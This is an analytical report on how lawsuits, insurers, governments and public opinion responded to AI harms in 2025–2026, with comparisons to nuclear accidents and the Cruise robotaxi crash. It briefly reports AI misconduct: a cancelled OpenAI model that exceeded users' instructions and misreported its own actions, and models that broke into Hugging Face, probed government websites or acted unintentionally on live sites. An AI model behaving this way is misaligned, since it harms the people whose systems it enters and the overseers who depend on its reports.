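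OpenAI then made a stricter decision in late September, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited a month or two longer for an upgrade and still had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

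GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public, so its cancellation was a response to test results. But the July break-in may have contributed. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, so a model that would have passed in June might have failed in September.

In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, but the restriction did not apply to the products its customers use.

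Some AI products are dropped before release. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that OpenAI had indefinitely shelved an erotic chatbot. Employees and investors had worried that users would become emotionally dependent on it and that children would see explicit material. This is one of the few known cases in which investors' concerns helped to stop a product. Adoption statistics don't capture it because the chatbot never had users to lose.

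### Lawsuits over chatbots

The clearest loss of use was at Character.AI, a smaller company whose chatbots play characters. Several families sued it, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides or psychological harm. In late November 2025, amid these lawsuits, it barred users under 18 from its main open-ended chat feature (K-12 Dive). In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle several of the suits. According to Fortune (2026), the court filings contain no admission of liability, and the companies haven't disclosed the terms, so outsiders can't compare the sums with the companies' revenue.

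Character.AI removed its product's main feature for under-18s and announced no date for restoring it. It plans a separate version for them instead. Teenagers' total chatbot use may have fallen much less than their use of Character.AI, because they could switch to another chatbot. Checking this would require comparing their use of all chatbots before and after the ban.

OpenAI faced a similar suit but continued to serve teenagers. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that its systems had detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them (Fortune, 2025). In the following months OpenAI announced parental controls and began work on predicting users' ages, according to NewsNation's *Google, chatbot start-up to settle teen suicide, self-harm lawsuits* (2026). If these measures work,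 they will reduce the harm per conversation but may hardly change the number of conversations.

### The largest copyright settlement

The biggest known payment concerns how Anthropic obtained its training data. Authors sued the company in 2024 for using pirated copies of their books to train its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement in the US. A judge gave final approval in July 2026 and rejected objections that the settlement was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them.

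Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which Fortune (2025) calculated was nearly a third of the revenue the company expected over the next year and more than a tenth of the $13 billion it had just raised. But investors had put in that $13 billion the same week, at a valuation of $183 billion, and the settlement was 0.8% of that valuation.

By the time the judge approved the settlement, roughly two years after the case was filed, Anthropic's growth had made the sum much smaller relative to its sales. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. If Anthropic earned even a third of that, the settlement came to about 4.5% of a year's revenue.

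The effect of a settlement on deployment depends on the form of the payment as well as its size. Anthropic pays once, for something it did in the past. It must delete the pirated files but may keep the models it trained, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. The settlement doesn't raise the cost of answering another question with Claude, so it gives the company no reason to serve fewer customers. Damages for harmful advice would work differently, because each new user adds to the risk of another claim.

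Copyright suits raise the cost of future models. Some of Anthropic's rivals, including OpenAI, have signed licensing deals worth millions of dollars with publishers, partly to avoid being sued, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement for AI Downloads* (2025). Keith Kupferschmid, who heads the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners, doubts that this will slow AI. He argued that Anthropic's settlement proved AI companies can pay for books and still innovate.

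Allen cites an estimate that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against US businesses in 2025, 140% more than in 2024. Recorded AI incidents rose by 55% over the same period. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that people are becoming more likely to sue over a given amount of harm, though the incident counts are too unreliable to establish this. If people are suing more readily, courts' effect on AI could grow even if AI became no more harmful, and a model of how deployment responds to harm, fitted to 2025 data, would underestimate that effect.

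### Insurers

Insurers could slow AI adoption even among businesses that have never had an accident. Allen, of the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that building owners follow fire codes mainly because they can't get fire insurance otherwise. He argues that if insurers refuse to cover AI, many firms will treat that almost like a legal ban.

Firms that use AI need insurance because AI companies accept little of the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A firm that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty answer can recover at most 2% of the loss from OpenAI. The main exception is intellectual property, where OpenAI and several rivals protect their customers against claims.

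Most existing business policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so firms may have been covered unintentionally. Insurers are now ending this accidental coverage. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses, available since January 2026, that remove generative AI from general liability policies. The first excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation). The second excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers a firm's products and finished work.

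Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. The insurers include Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley. Berkley's proposed clause covers any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was used. AIG, however, says it has no current plans to use the exclusion it requested. A lawyer quoted by Jergler in July said the extent of the exclusions might not be clear until firms renewed their policies.

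By November, trade journalists were reporting that the exclusions were spreading and that many firms hadn't noticed. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warns insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked their cover. Erin Kenneally makes the same point in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), though she has a commercial interest in it because her company aims to help insurers price AI risk. If they are right, the exclusions can't have slowed AI much so far, because a firm that doesn't know it has lost its cover has no reason to change its plans. Any slowdown would begin when insurers start refusing claims, and it could be sudden.

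Some insurers sell cover instead. CFC added AI to seven of its products in June 2026, and Munich Re pays out if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. The largest of these specialist policies pay up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay the authors.

In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed protection against AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. This suggests that firms would rather pay for protection than stop using AI. In a Lloyd's Market Association survey, 86% of underwriters expected their customers to use more AI over the next two to three years.

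Allen predicts that exclusions will slow adoption, but the paper does not measure how many firms have dropped or delayed AI projects because they lacked insurance. Its sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, developed one of the remedies it recommends. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think the worries will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyber insurance. Insurers began excluding computer-related losses from ordinary policies years before specialist cover became common, and firms kept moving their business online in the meantime.

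Allen replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that AI losses could be more correlated. If one fault in a popular model harmed 10,000 insured firms on the same day, insurers couldn't cover the losses with premiums from unaffected firms. They might all withdraw at once, and, as with severe warming, data from earlier years couldn't be used to estimate the effect.

### Revenue over the same months

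OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That quarter included the break-in, the pause, the slower release of Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Todd, superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July.

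The reactions can reduce a company's revenue even while it grows quickly. If OpenAI's revenue tripled but would otherwise have quadrupled, the reactions cost it a quarter of its sales. Revenue that triples in a year grows by about 9.6% a month, so if a one-month delay to a new model set OpenAI's whole growth path back by a month, its revenue would be about 9% lower than otherwise at any later date. The true loss would be smaller, because customers keep paying for the older models, and it would be hard to detect in a company growing this quickly.

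Economists disagree about whether climate damage causes a one-time loss or slows growth, and the same distinction applies to setbacks to AI deployment. A delayed release sets adoption back once. Monitoring continually uses extra computing power, and a lack of insurance could deter firms year after year, so a small effect of this kind could eventually matter more than a cancelled model.

OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The flat period began around the time the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so the cancellation may have reduced its sales. But customers could also have moved to Anthropic or Google, in which case total use of AI would have kept rising.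 The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November did not restore growth by the end of the month, although a few weeks may be too short for a new model to affect sales.

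## How have the public and governments reacted to AI harms?

Governments can restrict a whole industry, while courts and insurers usually deal with one company at a time. In 2026 the US government responded to a series of AI break-ins with a voluntary accord, and senators blocked bills that would have gone further. States passed binding laws, but many of these concerned children's chatbots or the water and electricity that data centres use. Public support for slowing AI was already high in 2023, before most of the harm occurred.

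### The dispute over warning shots

People who worry about catastrophic AI disagree about whether governments need a disaster before they act, and whether a disaster would even help.

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recommended an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, argued that there is no fire alarm for AGI. He cited a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. About 75% of the students who were alone reported it, but only about 10% of those who sat with two people who ignored it. A fire alarm lets everyone leave without looking foolish, including those who had already smelled smoke. Yudkowsky expected no event to do this for AGI, so he expected most people not to act until it was too late.

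Critics replied in 2023 that society was already paying attention, even though AI had done little damage by then. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. The critics expected governments to tighten the rules step by step as AI became visibly more capable, just like they had with many earlier technologies.

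In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (August 2026), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that politicians may act on AI as soon as they understand that a catastrophe could kill them too. With most earlier dangers, he says, they could wait for a disaster because their own lives weren't at stake. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the governments that first understood the bomb also hurried to build it.

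Some campaigners for a pause in AI development doubt that people learn much from disasters alone. For example, if an AI that runs hospital equipment killed intensive-care patients, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and the public might move on before investigators found the cause. These campaigners think a disaster leads to action only if people already know what it would mean and what to demand.

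*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, is less definite than the 2017 essay. It treats such events as hard to predict, but argues that society isn't ready to make good use of them.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a LessWrong post, lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event has to be likely, early enough, vivid, sudden and surprising. People have to blame AI for it and turn against AI development instead of wanting more of it, and someone needs to have a suitable policy ready. People probably wouldn't blame AI for an AI-assisted pandemic, given that scientists still can't agree where COVID-19 came from. A cyberattack on a power grid might lead governments to buy more AI for defence. The post concludes that it is quite plausible no warning shot will produce an adequate response.

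It uses "adequate" to mean a halt to the development of superintelligence. A reaction that delays a product by six months still matters to a forecast, even if it does nothing to prevent extinction.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, objects that the term "warning shot" is circular in practice, since people use it for whatever event would convince them. A modeller who counts only the events that led to action will conclude that warning shots always work. Modellers can avoid this by starting with the harms, including those that led to no action.

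### Support for slowing AI came early

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 US survey in which 48.9% of respondents thought "the pace of AI development" was too fast, 30.0% thought it was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 18.6% weren't sure. In the same survey, 71.0% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". The survey had 1,099 respondents and was nationally representative, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025).

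At least 22% of the sample therefore wanted to slow something they hadn't called too fast. People tend to agree with statements in polls, so the 71% probably overstates the demand for a slowdown.

Later polls asked different questions. The rows below come, in order, from a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and an NBC exit poll that Hendrix (2026) cites in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*.

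| Date in 2026 | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February to 20 March | 1,330 US citizens | New data centres in their area | 49% oppose, 21% support, 30% neutral |
| 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Choice between pairs of policies for advanced AI | Mandatory safety standards beat every alternative |
| October | US adults | Pace of AI development | Most say too fast |
| 3 November | Midterm voters | Role of AI and data centres in their vote for Congress | 56% say "crucial or major factor" |

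In 2023, 48.9% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, or 60% if we exclude those who weren't sure. A question that gave people less room to say "not sure" could have found a majority that year, so the change to "most" in October 2026 may not be a response to three years of harm.

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for such standards, and its method made people choose. But Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reached a similar result later that month, finding strong support for AI regulation among both Democrats and Republicans in a survey of more than 1,600 adults.

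The bigger change seems to be in how much people care. Someone can favour AI rules for years without ever voting on the issue. In August the AI Futures Project found no increase in public attention on its chosen survey measure, but in November 56% of voters told NBC that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their vote. The NBC question combined AI with data centres, and voters can call many issues major. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) lists the cost of living, tariffs and the war on Iran among the other reasons for the Democrats' victory.

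AI may also be becoming a partisan issue. In March, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote that it had not strongly polarised voters in advanced democracies. In November, a CBS exit poll found that voters who opposed a local data centre leaned towards Democratic candidates. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32% of Republicans. Two years earlier, in an experiment on election campaigns, Republicans were more willing than Democrats to ban AI, by 39% to 28%. These questions measure different things, but if the parties divide over AI, the reaction to the next accident will depend more on who is in office.

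### Experiments on reading about harm

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) is the most direct test of whether incidents change what people want. It compared people who had read about deceptive uses of AI in elections with people who hadn't. The readers were more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use, wanted stricter oversight of AI in elections, and preferred safety to innovation. A further experiment also found more support for halting AI development.

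The effect fits the wider research. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) summarises studies in which support for rules rose once people learned of specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination. Support also depended on people's ideology, trust in institutions and experience of technology. But people who support rules just after reading about a deception may not still do so at the next election, and outside an experiment they would also hear the company's side.

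People can change their minds about AI risk without an incident. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk on AI and extinction. The median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after the talk, and those who knew least about the subject shifted most. This supports Krueger's view that attention may be enough. But the audience had chosen to attend and began with a very high estimate, and the survey had no comparison group.

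*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings about extinction from AI raised public interest in regulating it, and recommends starting with more immediate harms.

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested messages on AI risk soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The story that worked across the political spectrum began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then presented the Hugging Face break-in as an "emerging" problem, and only then turned to catastrophe. This fits the campaigners' idea that people need preparation before an incident means much to them. But message testers look for persuasive arguments, so we can't tell from the result how much the break-in swayed people who never heard the message.

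### Washington after the break-ins

The Hugging Face break-in was close to a textbook warning shot, because the damage was small, it could clearly be blamed on AI, and it seemed to foretell something worse. More disclosures followed in September, when OpenAI reported that its models had got into or probed US and Australian government websites. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how public worry moved from cybersecurity to loss of control over AI.

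Senators responded quickly but passed no bill. By mid-September, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would give AI companies a legal duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, were unsure whether senators would even introduce a bill before the election.

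Other senators tried a faster route called unanimous consent, which skips the usual procedure but fails if any senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, tried and failed to pass an "AI Emergency Button Act" this way, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A Republican objection stopped a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. These failures are weaker evidence of the Senate's opinion than an ordinary vote would be.

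The White House chose self-regulation. In early September President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". On 29 September he signed a one-page accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu treats the accord as Washington's response to the series of safety failures, so it counts as a reaction to harm, although a weak one.

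In December, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed a date would not be breaking the law.

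The administration also created a "Super Intelligence Force", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and gave it 120 days to report on risks and opportunities. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) shows that the group is meant to limit regulation as well as restrain AI. Federal agencies have used legal force once. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about the security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

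An earlier order by Trump, by comparison, followed fears about what a model might do. In April Anthropic launched Mythos, whose hacking ability worried officials in Washington and Brussels. On 2 June Trump set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes the postponement to worries about American competitiveness.

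Mythos led to a voluntary scheme in about two months, without a disaster. The Hugging Face break-in, which did cause harm, led to a voluntary accord in about ten weeks. Two cases prove little, but actual harm doesn't seem to have brought a faster or much stronger federal response than feared harm did. This counts against forecasts that model the response as depending only on accumulated damage.

### States, schools and data centres

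State laws have more force, and their motives are more mixed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed dozens of technology bills in September 2026, according to Lau and colleagues' September roundup. Of these, Adam's Law is the clearest response to a harm, if it is named after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have crisis protocols, parental controls and outside child safety audits. Another law bars employers from leaving decisions on discipline and firing to AI alone. Both laws change how firms use AI more than how many people use it.

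California also set up a way to certify independent AI evaluators, and both New York and California have passed laws on the most advanced models. In each case, lawmakers seem to have been anticipating harms rather than reacting to them. California's first law on such models dates from September 2025, ten months before the Hugging Face break-in. Florida sought a stronger remedy, which would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

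In September the two largest US school districts announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all pupils. No single incident prompted the bans. The usual worry is that pupils learn less when a chatbot does their work. This harm builds up slowly and would hardly appear in a database of incidents, so a model based on such databases would have missed both bans.

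Data centres have provoked the most widespread binding response. People near them worry about electricity bills, water and the effect on their area. Some of these harms have already happened, and others are forecast for data centres that haven't been built yet. In September Newsom signed seven laws on data centres' energy and water use. Marwick reports that ballot measures to curb data centres passed overwhelmingly around the country in November. The new governor of Texas and a new senator from South Carolina both ran on a moratorium.

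Marwick thinks data centres are the tech industry's weak point because people can see them. A voter can't easily stop a chatbot from giving bad advice, but can oppose a data centre at a planning meeting. People who are angry about AI for other reasons may therefore vote against the local data centre. If so, the size of the reaction would reflect AI's total unpopularity, and would seem far too large to a modeller who considered only the harm from data centres' water and electricity use.

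### Reactions that loosened or blocked rules

Some reactions have protected AI from restraint. In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but didn't match the commitments. Within a week, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against the companies that make them.

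Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. The subscribers allege that the public pledges amounted to such an agreement. They say the slowdown would harm customers, who would pay the same for models that improve more slowly. The companies can answer that each leader stated an opinion in public and that two of them promised nothing. A judge would also have to decide whether four people can sue on behalf of all subscribers.

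Even a weak case could matter, because it makes it riskier for companies to slow down together, and a company that slows down alone can lose customers to rivals. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. OpenAI still acted alone a week after the suit, pausing training of its most capable models.

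Federal officials have pushed back against state AI laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. The White House has also proposed overriding some of these laws in a policy framework, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists as not enacted. A Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models would override state laws as well. That bill could restrain AI companies more or less than they are now, depending on how often the government used its new power.

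The EU began regulating AI before most of the harm occurred, then proposed delaying some of its rules while harm was growing. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. The first bans applied from February 2025, and most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Recorded AI incidents rose by 55% that year, so a fall in harm can't explain the proposal.

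Other European measures have gone ahead. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Italy issued a decree on liability under the AI Act, and the EU and 20 governments adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The call has no legal force, but it shows that the concern isn't limited to the United States.

### Strength, delay and persistence

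The fastest official reactions have been the weakest. An executive order or an accord can follow an event within two or three months because it relies on companies to cooperate. Adam's Law, which binds companies, came about 13 months after the Raine family sued. The EU's high-risk rules would have taken more than five years from proposal to application even without a delay.

Developers move faster than any of these responses. The minimum controls under the White House accord are due about six months after the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI has already released two new flagship models since the break-in.

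How long government reactions last depends heavily on the type of rule. New York City blocked ChatGPT on its school networks in January 2023, lifted the block about four months later, and introduced new restrictions in 2026. Biden's executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, but Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out that the June 2026 scheme closely resembles the old requirement, except that companies may now decline. So a reaction can disappear and return in a weaker form, whether harm is rising or falling. State statutes should last longer, since a legislature has to vote to repeal them, but Colorado postponed its law before it took effect.

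The November elections could strengthen the federal reaction. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chips and data centres, and they can issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. Passing a law is harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and Trump could veto them. With full attendance, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to do that, so a strict federal law before 2029 probably requires either Trump's consent or an event serious enough to split his party.

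## How much did accidents slow earlier technologies?

Most reactions to AI's harms are less than three years old, so nobody knows how long they will last, but older technologies have longer records. After accidents or scares, utilities built fewer nuclear reactors, a company withdrew its self-driving cars, regulators grounded an airliner, and most of Europe kept genetically modified crops out of its fields. These slowdowns were rarely worldwide, and in the most famous case, American nuclear power, the decline began before the accident at Three Mile Island.

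### American reactors before Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped and about half of the reactor's core melted, but little radiation got out. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) cites an estimate that people within 16 km received about 0.08 millisieverts, roughly two weeks of natural background radiation. Researchers have found no effect on anyone's health. The clean-up cost about $1 billion.

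US regulators then approved no new reactors for about thirty years, but the small harm from the accident was not the only reason. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) shows that the industry was already in trouble. About 40% of American reactor cancellations came before 1979. The last order came in 1978, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

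One reason was that growth in electricity use slowed from about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis to about 3% a year afterwards. Over ten years, demand nearly doubles at 7% but grows by only about a third at 3%, so a utility that had planned for the faster growth needed little more than a third of the extra capacity. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then rose to about 20% around 1980, which made reactors much more expensive to finance because owners have to pay for them years before they sell any electricity.

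Reactor costs were also rising before the accident. They rose by 190% across the 48 reactors that builders started from 1967 onwards and finished before it, according to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) cites a count showing that the regulator's guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Some of those guides may have been reactions to smaller failures. If so, harm was already gradually slowing nuclear power before the famous accident that was blamed for the slowdown.

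### What the accident added

The accident had its clearest effect on reactors under construction at the time. Pielke reports that their median cost, excluding interest, was 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident, and that they took 2.2 times as long to build. He blames regulators, who demanded changes to half-built plants and sometimes made builders tear out finished work.

The 2.8 figure overstates the accident's effect because the earlier group includes cheap plants from the 1960s. Costs were already rising steeply within that group, so reactors finished in the 1980s would probably have cost far more than that group's median even without the accident.

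Management also affected how long reactors took to build and how much they cost. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two cost estimates for American reactors that entered service in 1987. A typical reactor took 98 months and cost $2.5 billion before interest, while a better-run one took 72 months and cost $1.5 billion. Both had to satisfy the same regulator after the same accident. In the paper's scenario for explaining the gap, the regulator causes about 36% of the cost of redoing work, and designers, managers and builders cause the rest.

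Even sceptics such as Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, agree that the accident raised costs through stricter rules and longer construction, which increased interest charges. The dispute is about whether utilities would have ordered more reactors in the 1980s without it. They had so much spare capacity that they probably wouldn't have ordered many.

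Nuclear generation also more than doubled by 1990 as builders finished the delayed plants, even though new orders had collapsed. A forecaster who tracked only electricity output would have missed the slowdown for a decade.

### Chernobyl and the rest of the world

The reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 did far more harm. Csereklyei reports that 58 people died from the explosion or from very high doses of radiation, and that the authorities moved about 315,000 people from their homes. The World Health Organization expected about 2,200 further deaths among cleanup workers.

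Csereklyei estimated the effect of accidents on reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. The model predicts how much new capacity a country starts to build each year from its starts the year before, its energy use, and whether an accident is still affecting it. Three Mile Island had a strong effect in the United States but almost none worldwide. Chernobyl had a worldwide coefficient of −0.82, or −0.54 if the model allows for a general downward trend. These are on a logarithmic scale, so the fall in new construction is

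1 − e^(−0.82) = 56%

1 − e^(−0.54) = 42%

Both figures are rough. Nobody started a reactor in more than half of the country-years. Zero has no logarithm, so Csereklyei added one megawatt to every observation, and a different small number would have changed the result. The study also ran 30,504 versions of the model, varying how long each accident affected each country, and kept the one that fitted best, which tends to make effects look stronger.

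Chernobyl's effect wore off in China by 1995, in India by 1999 and in South Korea by 2005. In Germany, Belgium and Canada it lasted until the data ended in 2009. A capital's distance from Chernobyl didn't explain how long the effect lasted.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) finds a sharp drop in the growth of the world's fleet immediately after Chernobyl, mostly in democracies. But it counts working reactors, and a reactor takes at least four or five years to build. Reactors due to open in 1987 mostly resulted from decisions made in the 1970s, and construction starts had been falling worldwide since 1977. Part of the drop that the paper attributes to Chernobyl must therefore have earlier causes.

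Their evidence on politics is more useful. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. Nuclear power's rivals had opposed it for decades, and the accident seems to have made their lobbying more effective.

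Some national reactions to nuclear accidents had less effect than they seemed to. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its plants, but *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) describes a programme that local opposition had already stalled. Only one of the four power stations on order had a realistic chance of completion. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but about two-thirds of their plants were still running at the end of that year. Germany, by contrast, responded to the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan by immediately closing several reactors, and shut its last ones in 2023.

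Other countries kept building. France typically finished its standard reactors in 65 to 90 months, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that costs in South Korea fell continuously. Koomey and colleagues point out that the Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility and have not been independently audited. Most construction has since moved east. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*, builders started ten reactors in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. World nuclear output reached a record that year.

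### Self-driving cars

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, and Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

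Cruise's conduct after the crash made the reaction stronger. California's regulator said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology and had not at first disclosed the dragging. The company later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. A forecast that based the reaction on injuries alone would have predicted a much milder penalty.

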